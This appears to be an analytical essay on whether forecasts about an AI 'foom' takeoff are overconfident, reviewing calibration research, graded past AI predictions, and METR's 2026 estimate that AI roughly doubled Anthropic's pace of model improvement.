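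Calibration seems to depend heavily on how difficult the questions are. Across 16 of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiments, the share of correct answers ranged from 43% to 92%, while average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. People noticed that some tests were harder than others but didn't adjust enough, so they were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. In the hardest tests, people had to tell whether European or Asian children had drawn a picture, or whether a share price would rise, and their confidence was unrelated to whether they were right. If the effect is real, it suggests that people will be overconfident about a question as hard as foom, whichever answer they favour.

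People are less well calibrated when they give ranges. In the late 1960s, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked business students at Harvard to estimate uncertain quantities. All the students gave 50% ranges and extreme limits, but the instructions for the extremes varied between groups.

| Extreme limits that the students gave | True values that should fall outside | True values that did |
|---|---|---|
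| 1% and 99% | 2% | 46% |
| 0.1% and 99.9% | 0.2% | 40% |
| Minimum and maximum possible | none | 47% |
| "Astonishingly" low and high | not defined | 38% |

Students who claimed to be 99.8% sure were wrong 200 times as often as they should have been. They were wrong almost as often as those who claimed 98%, which suggests that people asked for extreme limits give much the same range whatever the percentage. Other researchers found similar results. Across the studies in the review, 20% to 50% of true values typically fell outside 98% ranges.

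In a 1973 study, 31 people were overconfident when forecasting 14 quantities, including the US consumer price index for December 1970, even though they could see past values. For 11 of the quantities, a range from the lowest to the highest past value would have contained the true value. For the other three, extending the obvious trend would have come close. The participants instead relied on their own ideas about what would happen, and 42% of the true values fell outside their 98% ranges.

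Forecast ranges were less reliable further into the future. When 32 graduate students managed a simulated factory, 7% of outcomes fell outside their ranges for one day ahead and 32% fell outside their ranges for three days ahead. Three simulated days are very different from several real years, but the result gives no reason to expect better ranges for distant events.

Lichtenstein and colleagues discuss a $3 million study of nuclear reactor safety that used limits of 5% and 95% at each stage. If experts set all of those limits too close together, the errors build up instead of cancelling. Davidson and Houlden's simulation of an intelligence explosion could have the same problem, because it draws its inputs from ranges that the researchers chose partly by judgement.

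These results depend heavily on how the questions are asked. In a 1975 experiment, when people stated the limits of a 98% range for each quantity, 34% of the true values fell outside those ranges. Others were given set values and stated probabilities, such as the probability that Canada had more than 25 million people, and only 5% of true values fell outside the ranges their answers implied. Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman found a smaller difference in 2004. They asked some people directly for an 80% range and asked others for its lower and upper ends as separate questions. The ranges contained the truth 39% of the time with the direct question and 57% of the time with separate questions. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author cite these figures as evidence that two supposedly equivalent methods measure different things. According to *Overconfident Pessimism*, separate questions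 improve the ranges because they make people think of reasons the value might be low as well as reasons it might be high.

Another procedure, quoted in *How To Survey Confidence* on Hanson's blog, left experts substantially less overconfident than in previous studies. Experts first gave realistic lower and upper limits and a best guess, then said how confident they were that the range contained the truth. After the researchers adjusted for the different levels of confidence, the 80% ranges contained the truth 68% of the time. A forecaster who gives a 90% range for the length of a takeoff might therefore give quite different answers if asked separately for the chance that it lasts less than a month and the chance that it lasts more than five years. Surveys of beliefs about foom should ask both ways.

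Expertise does not reliably improve calibration. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, asked information technology professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego, about both the industry and the university, so each group was expert on only one subject. Experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth but also narrower, so they contained it about as often as non-experts' ranges did. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave psychology graduate students 50 questions about psychology and 50 about other things. The students got 76% right on both halves, and their calibration was the same on both.

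AI researchers' best guesses about takeoff probably deserve more weight than an outsider's, but the width of their ranges doesn't automatically deserve the same trust.

### Weather forecasters

Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, reported on 1,951 predictions he had labeled by confidence. The "almost certain" predictions came true 98.5% of the time, the "normal probability" ones 94%, and the "doubtful" ones 79%.

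By the late 1960s the United States Weather Bureau had much larger records. Lichtenstein and colleagues show curves for three periods after the forecast, using forecasts of rain and snow made between April 1967 and March 1968. Each curve is based on more than 16,800 forecasts. The stated probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of only three percentage points for the earliest period, immediately after the forecast, and by five points for the latest. Forecasters also gave good ranges for the next day's highest temperature. In two experiments, 27% and 21% of the true values fell outside ranges that should have missed 25%.

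Murphy attributed the Bureau's results to years of practice with probabilities and to the forecasts being part of the job. The forecasters also learned quickly and often whether they had been right, which *Overconfident Pessimism* gives as the main reason for their accuracy. Someone who predicts the speed of a takeoff may wait decades for one answer. Doing forecasting work doesn't guarantee good calibration, however. In a 1971 study, 28 participants forecast temperatures and rainfall up to five days ahead. By the reviewers' estimate, 30% of the true values fell outside their 98% ranges. The business students did worse, but 30% is still 15 times the ideal rate of 2%.

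How well calibrated a forecaster appears can depend on how the event is defined. Researchers who analysed a year of rain forecasts from Hartford, Connecticut, were unsure whether the forecasters had meant to count a trace of rain, less than a hundredth of an inch. The six-hour forecasts looked very well calibrated if traces counted and too high if they didn't. A forecaster's record on foom could likewise depend on whether some future acceleration counts as foom, and there would be far fewer cases to average out the effect of that decision.

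### Tricky questions and random error

Some psychologists think that these experiments create much of the overconfidence they measure. In *Probabilistic Mental Models*, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) argue that people judge their own knowledge well when the questions are a fair sample of a familiar subject. For example, a person who doesn't know which of two German cities is larger may choose the one with a team in the top football league. This rule was right for 91% of the pairs of West German cities with over 100,000 people in which only one city had such a team. A person who has learned how reliable the rule is will be 91% confident in her answers, and she will be calibrated on randomly chosen pairs of this kind.

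But people who write quizzes like surprising answers. If 30 of every 100 such pairs in a quiz are exceptions to the rule, instead of the usual nine, she will still be 91% confident but get only 70% right. She will look badly overconfident because the quiz writer chose questions to mislead her.

Gigerenzer and colleagues also distinguish confidence in a single answer from an estimate of how many answers were right. They predicted that the two would differ systematically, because people judge a single answer about cities using facts about cities, but judge a whole test by comparing it with earlier tests. Their two experiments confirmed this. A person can therefore be overconfident about each claim but realistic about their overall record, so it is worth asking forecasters how many of their 90% claims they expect to fail.

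Random error can also make people look overconfident. Suppose a person's private beliefs are perfectly calibrated and she is 90% sure of each of 100 claims, but she carelessly writes "100%" for 20 of them. About 18 of those 20 will come true, so she will look overconfident at 100% even though she doesn't tend to overrate what she knows. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev et al., 1994) shows that the direction of the apparent bias can depend on the analysis. Researchers who group claims by stated probability tend to find overconfidence. Those who start from the real probabilities and average people's estimates tend to find underconfidence, since an error in judging something certain can only make the estimate too low.

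In *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) use similar arguments to challenge the hard-easy effect. On a confidence scale from 50% to 100%, someone who is guessing can only be overconfident, and someone who is always right can only be underconfident. That alone produces overconfidence on hard tests and underconfidence on easy ones. Luck in the choice of questions also produces this pattern. A group that knows 75% of a subject and is 75% confident may happen to get questions on which it scores 70%. Its test will then look hard and the group will look overconfident by five points, while a similar group that scores 80% will look underconfident. When Juslin and colleagues allowed for both problems in a review of experiments with two-choice questions, the hard-easy effect almost vanished. They found very little support for a general bias in how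 people think about such questions.

Others dispute that conclusion. Harvey (1997) reports that some overconfidence remains after researchers correct the choice of questions. Harvey also objects that those who blame random error seem to use "overconfidence" to mean something other than what psychologists set out to explain. Sieck (2007) cites experiments by Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky in which question selection did not fully explain overconfidence. Juslin and colleagues reply that studies of this kind used difficult questions, and so may only have rediscovered the hard-easy effect. The evidence from two-choice quizzes is too disputed to support a strong presumption that people who hold a view about foom are overconfident.

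The evidence that people's ranges are too narrow is stronger. Juslin and colleagues' review covers questions with two answers, and the artefacts of a scale from 50% to 100% do not arise when people state a range in dollars or years. Tricky questions can't easily explain the 1973 study either, because past values would have been a good guide to nearly all the answers. Small slips in stating limits are also unlikely to explain why ranges missed the truth 40% of the time when people claimed 99.8% confidence. Even with Soll and Klayman's better method, 80% ranges missed the truth more than twice as often as they should have.

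But there is no fixed amount by which to widen a person's range for the length of a takeoff, because the size of the error varies with the method of questioning. A correction based on quiz answers would be right only if takeoff were about as hard to judge as the quiz. In *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), the psychologist Jon Baron writes that in the research he knows, no mathematical fix works consistently, though some psychological methods "might help a lot".

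## How past forecasts about AI have turned out

Past forecasts are a more reliable guide than quiz results to how much to trust people's forecasts about AI. People have made forecasts about AI since the 1950s, and by late 2026 enough of them could be checked to show which way forecasters tended to err.

A forecast can predict progress too late or too early, and its range of dates can be too narrow. Suppose a forecaster's best guess for an event is 2040, with a 90% range of 2035 to 2045, and the event happens in 2026. The best guess was too late and the range was too narrow. A range of 2025 to 2090 would have included the true date despite the poor best guess. Critics who accuse believers in foom of overprecision mean that their ranges are too narrow, but most published scores measure only whether forecasts were too late or too early.

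### From Dartmouth to Kurzweil

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) drew on 257 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. The dates showed no sign of converging. Excluding those after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for everyone else. More than a third of all the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and the predictions that had already failed followed the same pattern.

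Every prediction of human-level AI that had failed by 2012 gave a date that was too early. This is partly because a date that is too late cannot be proven wrong until human-level AI exists. Any list of failed predictions compiled before then will therefore include only dates that were too early.

Some famous early predictions about AI were too optimistic, and others were too pessimistic. In 1955 four leading researchers, including John McCarthy and Claude Shannon, proposed a summer project for ten people at Dartmouth College. They were far too optimistic in expecting significant progress in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. Armstrong and his co-authors think this would have looked like the most reliable forecast of its day, because the organisers had built computers and had a record of solving hard problems by breaking them into parts.

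Ten years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in computing, compared AI research to alchemy. He correctly predicted that the optimism of the time would fade, and he understood why computers would struggle with ambiguous language. But his suggestion that digital computers might be near their limits was far too pessimistic. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that computer scientists had good reasons to doubt an outsider, but should at least have allowed that Dreyfus might be right.

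The futurist Ray Kurzweil made many predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Armstrong and colleagues split them into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them, allowing each two extra years to come true. Of the predictions they assessed, the volunteers rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, and could not classify the rest. The researchers thought 42% was impressive because many of the predictions were quite specific.

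Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned found that 102 of 108 predictions were correct (94%), or 127 of 147 (86%) in another count. He gave no probabilities, so nobody can draw a calibration curve for his predictions, but he clearly overestimated how well he had done. Armstrong and colleagues advise paying more attention to his model, which extends exponential trends in computing, than to his personal judgement. The episode is also a reason to prefer records scored by someone other than the forecaster.

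### The foom debate, fifteen years on

Hanson and Yudkowsky made many smaller predictions while they argued about foom between 2008 and 2013. The essay *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, written about fifteen years after the debate began, compares them with what happened. Its author asked, for each disagreement, which man's readers would have been more surprised by the following years. The answer seemed fairly clear in five cases.

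| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Who did better, in the essay's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which will come first, AI or copies of human brains running on computers? | AI | Brain copies, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Will an improvement in one AI project help the others much? | No | Yes | Hanson |
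| What matters most for progress? | Algorithms | Computing power and accumulated content | Hanson |

The evidence went most clearly against Yudkowsky in the last case, which concerned computing power. He had estimated that a mind about as smart as a human could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. But from 2012 to 2020, the computing power that researchers used to train leading systems doubled about every six months, and most of the progress depended on it. The essay concludes that Hanson did a little better overall, although readers who care most about Cyc might call it a draw.

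Several readers disputed the scoring. One would have given the question about sharing to Yudkowsky, because developers usually train each new language model from scratch. Others replied that developers can sometimes merge models by averaging their internal numbers, and that hobbyists often train small models on the output of large ones. Another reader pointed out that Hanson's enthusiasm for Cyc implied that AI would need a lot of custom engineering for separate skills, so a follower of Hanson should have been astonished by one simple network that can do many things. Yet another thought Yudkowsky had clearly won on how general AI systems would be and how soon they would come, while Hanson had clearly won on computing power and huge investment.

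The essay also tried to check Yudkowsky's later claim that he had predicted in the debate that simple designs would generalise widely. A search of the debate's roughly 700 pages found no clear statement of this. Yudkowsky had said that human-level AI would work across many fields, which is a claim about breadth rather than simplicity. Like Kurzweil's grading, this shows how hard it is to score predictions that were not stated precisely at the time.

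The comparison covers only five cases and includes almost no probabilities, so it cannot show whether either man was calibrated. It is relevant to one part of foom, whether a single project could leave all the others behind. Hanson's main point was that this is less likely if improvements spread easily between projects. The comparison provides little evidence about how fast the whole field might advance once AI does the research.

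### The 2022 tournament

The largest test with stated probabilities is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics answered 172 questions and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 questions were known, and the institute scored the forecasts on them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

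Four of the outcomes were AI milestones. Three were scores on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The table shows the probabilities each group had given to what happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

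| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters expected slower progress than the other group. Whether they were also overconfident depends on how closely the four outcomes were linked. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' forecasts imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance that all four would happen. But one mistake about how fast language models would improve could have caused all four misses. If the outcomes were as closely linked as possible, the chance of all four would be 2.3%, the probability the superforecasters gave the least likely one. Giving 2.3% to something that happened is still a poor result, but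 it is much weaker evidence of overconfidence than four separate failures would be.

The forecasters overestimated progress in two climate technologies, so they did not underestimate technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters' median forecast for the carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air that year was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

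On all of these questions, experts expected more progress in their own field than superforecasters did. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. The AI experts may therefore have been more accurate partly because specialists tend to expect a lot from their field, as well as because of what they knew about AI.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Such rules do well on unlikely events that don't happen and quantities that change slowly, and many of the questions were about these. The groups' median forecasts were much more accurate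 than a typical individual's, but they did not beat the trend rule.

### Short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk

The correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views about the distant future deserved more trust.

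In this tournament, the most accurate people did not differ clearly from the least accurate in their views on long-run risk. Superforecasters therefore cannot cite their general record to support their usual scepticism about dramatic AI scenarios, nor can AI experts cite the higher probabilities they gave to the four AI milestones to support their greater worry.

Forecasting skill may still be useful for long-run questions despite a correlation near zero. Scores on 38 questions, some of them closely related, depend a lot on luck. If such scores have a correlation of 0.5 with people's ability, a true correlation of 0.3 between ability and beliefs would appear as 0.15, which would be hard to distinguish from zero with 169 people. The long-run questions were also about catastrophes by 2100, not the speed of a takeoff.

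More forecasts can be checked in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does, the superforecasters will have made a much worse mistake than they made about the olympiad, because they gave it such a low chance.

### The olympiad bet

In their 2021 debate, Christiano and Yudkowsky also made forecasts about the mathematical olympiad. They were looking for events before any takeoff that they would predict differently because of their views of progress. They had trouble finding many, but they disagreed about whether an AI would win a gold medal at the olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this less than an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%.

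Yudkowsky won, having given a gold medal by 2025 at least twice the probability that Christiano had. Someone who previously trusted the two men equally should now favour Yudkowsky by at least 2 to 1, which is a modest change. Both men had thought the medal unlikely, but both were closer to the truth than the average superforecaster in the 2022 tournament.

The result also does little to settle their larger dispute about sudden jumps. Christiano had argued that a slightly worse version of an impressive technology usually comes first. The olympiad fits that pattern, since Google DeepMind's systems had performed at silver-medal standard a year before the gold. Christiano lost the bet because progress was faster than he expected, but it was not obviously more abrupt.

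### Ranges that could not all be right

The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2025) found a way to detect overprecision before the outcomes were known. In late 2024 he asked readers of his website to answer 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. For many of the questions, readers had to give a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. One question was what percentage of human participants in programming contests the best available AI system would beat.

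The ranges readers gave for this question were so narrow, and differed so much, that no possible answer would fall inside more than half of them. For example, if half the readers say 30–50% and the other half say 80–95%, at least half are wrong whatever the result. At most half of the readers who claimed to be 90% sure could therefore be right on this question. Anyone who was very unsure could have answered 0–100%.

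Carlini saw the same overconfidence throughout the survey. This matters because calibration is an average over many questions, and the result on a single question could be an accident. Some readers were 90% sure that the most valuable AI companies would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion, whereas one cautious reader gave a range from $2 billion to $20 trillion. Some put the upper end of their range for programming contests below 50%, a level that OpenAI's o1 model had probably already passed when they answered.

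Carlini saw this fault both in people who expected AGI to put everyone out of work and in people who thought language models would never be useful. His method can't show which group was further from the truth, since it depends only on how the ranges overlap, but nobody can blame the result on an unlucky outcome or on hindsight. However, his readers were volunteers, and some may have entered a narrow range without much thought.

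The same test could detect overconfidence about takeoff before any takeoff happens. Suppose a survey asked for 90% ranges for the time between automated AI research and superintelligence, and half the ranges ended before the other half began. At least half of the respondents would be wrong, so the group as a whole would be too confident.

### Benchmarks and revenue since 2025

Most forecasts made in 2025 also underestimated how fast AI would progress. At the end of that year, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP, its regular panel, about the hardest problems on a programming test called LiveCodeBench Pro. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached 33%.

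One reader noted that this set had only 15 problems, so the new model had solved five. Each of the four best earlier models had solved only one, but together they had solved three different problems. The jump from one to five therefore exaggerates how much AI's abilities had grown. Even so, a level that the median expert didn't expect until 2030 had arrived at least four years early.

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared the previous 18 months of AI progress with his own forecasts and those of several groups. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), he concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

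| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
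| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

In June 2026, FrontierMath's publisher released a new version that, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Forecasts made in 2025 were about the old version, so the 94% figure may not be fully comparable with them. But the 40% score came before the correction and was already higher than Todd had forecast for a year later.

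Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he did not know whether that would continue, so he often chose a figure halfway between the new trend and the old one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. When low scores double at a steady pace, going from 10% to 20% takes as long as going from 2% to 4%, but he had expected something closer to a rise from 10% to 12% in that time. The second mistake would lead anyone to underestimate exponential progress, which may help explain why so many groups erred in the same direction.

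Three of his five formal forecasts were still within his stated ranges, and the other two were much too slow. If those were 90% ranges, a calibrated forecaster would miss at least two out of five about 8% of the time. This hints that his ranges were too narrow, but five related questions are not enough to establish it.

Some things moved no faster than people expected. Todd and most other forecasters expected that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment, and by October 2026 it had not. He also forecast that the leading companies' revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026, which may prove too high. He thinks the leaders of AI companies were the main group that expected too much, though only by a little. Developments they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months.

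A harsher assessment comes from AI Forecast Ledger, a website without named authors that collects prominent public predictions. In September 2026, its *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed 11 forecasts, five of them settled. Of those five, only the prediction of a gold medal at the olympiad had come true. The four misses included Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

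The two assessments conflict less than they seem to, because they grade predictions differently. A hit-or-miss grade treats a prediction that comes true six months late the same as one that never comes true, while Todd measured how late the predictions were. The website also selects the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be bolder than average. Company leaders can expect too much while expert panels expect too little, so no single correction suits every forecaster.

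### Mathematics

The largest gap between forecast and outcome is in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to first solve an unsolved problem of the same class as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Todd notes that by October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

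The median was therefore 28 years too late. As a group, the researchers expected much slower progress than occurred, but the median doesn't show how surprised each of them should have been. A researcher whose own median was 2054 might have given a solution by 2026 a 10% chance and been unlucky, or given it a one in a thousand chance and been badly overconfident. Todd, who did state a probability, had given AI a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027. He calls this "woefully off", although events with a 7% probability happen about one time in 14.

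Opinions had shifted before the breakthrough. The 277 experts who answered a similar question for LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) in August and September of that year were more optimistic, though LEAP also counted a solution in which AI had only given substantial help.

Sceptics made confident errors as well. When the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Todd had assumed there might be a large gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need new insights. Many people doubt on similar grounds that AI could do original AI research. The results in mathematics weaken that doubt but do not remove it, because a computer can check a proof quickly, while testing an idea about AI may take weeks of experiments.

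### Grading "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) contains the forecasts most closely related to foom. In this detailed scenario, AI fully automates coding early in 2027, and superintelligence follows by the end of the year. It also includes many figures for earlier months, so its authors could check whether events were keeping pace with the scenario.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the pace of actual progress with the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. If the scenario puts a milestone 12 months away and it takes 16, progress is moving at 75% of the predicted pace. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found an overall pace of about 65%. In July, they added that newer data suggested about 75%.

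Results for individual measures varied widely around the average. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reached about $20 billion, compared with the $18 billion predicted for that time. The length of coding tasks AI could complete grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central forecast from the authors' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of their originally published curve. The two comparisons differ because the published graph contained an error.

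Like Kurzweil, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded themselves, but they were much less generous. Averaging over individual predictions would have given a pace of 75% or a median of 84%. They preferred to average over categories, which gave between 58% and 66%, and they published their calculations.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) published a second grading in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. It put the pace at roughly 70–90%, depending on the measures and the averaging method. Some of the improvement may have come about because they dropped older predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores that had fallen far short. They also admitted several clear misses. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, leading AI companies were less secure than the scenario supposed, and a survey measure of how much the public cared about AI showed no progress.

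The scenario was therefore somewhat too fast, but this doesn't mean that its authors were overconfident, because they had never said they were sure of 2027. They explained in a note added in November 2025 that 2027 was the single most likely year in their forecasts, but their medians were later. A forecast can peak in 2027 and still have more than half of its probability on later years. Readers who took the scenario as a prediction that AI would probably follow this timetable were more confident in it than its authors were.

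Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecasts have also moved a good deal. Between the end of 2025 and April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that makes human programmers dispensable from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Lifland had forecast a similar milestone for 2030 when an earlier version of their model gave December 2028. He had added time for problems that might be missing from the model, and in August 2026 he thought his later date looked better. Three months later, he and his colleagues expected an even more capable AI in 2027, which would make both 2030 and December 2028 too late.

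In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Halstead guarded well against overprecision. He thought the model was too sure when it gave programmer-replacing AI a 70% chance by January 2030 and almost 90% by January 2035, so he lowered these figures to 60% and 80%. Kokotajlo's reasoning was weaker. He became slightly more confident because three methods of extrapolation gave nearly the same date, but he had guessed the inputs for all three himself, so the agreement counts for much less than three independent confirmations. The update also acknowledges that its authors may have unconsciously chosen inputs that fitted their existing views.

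### Why these scores do not test takeoff speed

Almost all these forecasts are about how quickly AI improves while people still do much of the research. Takeoff speed is how quickly it improves after AI takes over that work. Two forecasters in 2022 could both have expected AI to win an olympiad gold medal in 2035 but disagreed about what would follow. One might have thought automated researchers would then make ten years of progress in a few months, and the other that progress would continue at its usual pace. When AI won gold in 2025, it showed that both forecasts were ten years too late, but it gave no reason to prefer either view of takeoff.

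The graded predictions in "AI 2027" end in mid-2026, before the scenario's takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. The scenario could be accurate up to the takeoff and completely wrong afterwards. In February 2026, Kokotajlo expected the takeoff to last about a year and Lifland about two, and no outcome since then has shown whose estimate is closer.

The record of past forecasts is evidence about when a takeoff might start. Forecasters who underestimated how fast AI would improve at coding and mathematics have probably also set too late a date for when AI can do AI research, so they should move that date earlier. They should also be wary of giving tiny probabilities to rapid progress, given how often it has surprised them. But the record has not yet disproved the view that a takeoff would last ten years because experiments need time and computer chips.

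One measure in the scenario, how much AI speeds up the work of AI researchers, bears more directly on the question. In August 2026 it was further behind schedule than most of the others, partly because the authors had lowered their estimate of the starting point. In November, after METR's new assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues judged that it was five months ahead of schedule, which they called "very unexpected". If the people who follow this measure most closely can change their estimate that much in three months, a narrow forecast range is hard to justify, whether for fast or slow progress.

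## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

For most of the foom debate, AI could not do AI research, so nobody could measure how much it helped. By 2026, AI companies were keeping detailed records of how much their systems helped their researchers, and Anthropic let outsiders study its records.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Staff from METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

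METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. The team said that a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

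The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models, including some it had not released, have risen by about 29 points a year. That is about 1.9 times as fast as before, which implies an earlier pace of about 15 points a year.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
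|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times |
| 95% interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, possibly 1.3 or 3 |

The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Changing an assumption about the distribution of task difficulty can move the estimate anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. Quoting 1.5 to 2.8 as the full range of possibilities would therefore be overprecise.

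A rise in test scores may also overstate the gain in useful ability. In March 2026, a METR research note reported that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests.

An estimate of 1.1 would mean that progress had hardly accelerated, so METR's greater confidence rests partly on other evidence, most of which the public cannot see. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Publishing it might not settle the matter, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

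Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust METR. It controlled its own conclusions and openly criticised the redactions, although it acknowledged that such criticism could lead companies to deny it access in future. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that member's work.

Anthropic's own estimates were similar but less public. In August it announced that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa, the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. Anthropic's safety policy uses a factor of two as a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it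 plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The data left too much uncertainty about the true figure to justify an unqualified "not yet".

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

Faster progress is evidence of self-improvement only if AI caused it. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but said this was substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause. But it thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about AI's share, and one said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

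After the assessment appeared, the blogger nostalgebraist proposed a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Nobody credited that change to AI doing research, because AI agents were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models showed no similar speedup until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic was getting the same benefit from this kind of training a year later.

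This would help explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes every developer, because OpenAI's earlier speed-up raises the old rate for the whole industry. METR also said its estimate could be too high if Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow. But nostalgebraist worked from public scores, and METR based its 80% partly on evidence it could not publish.

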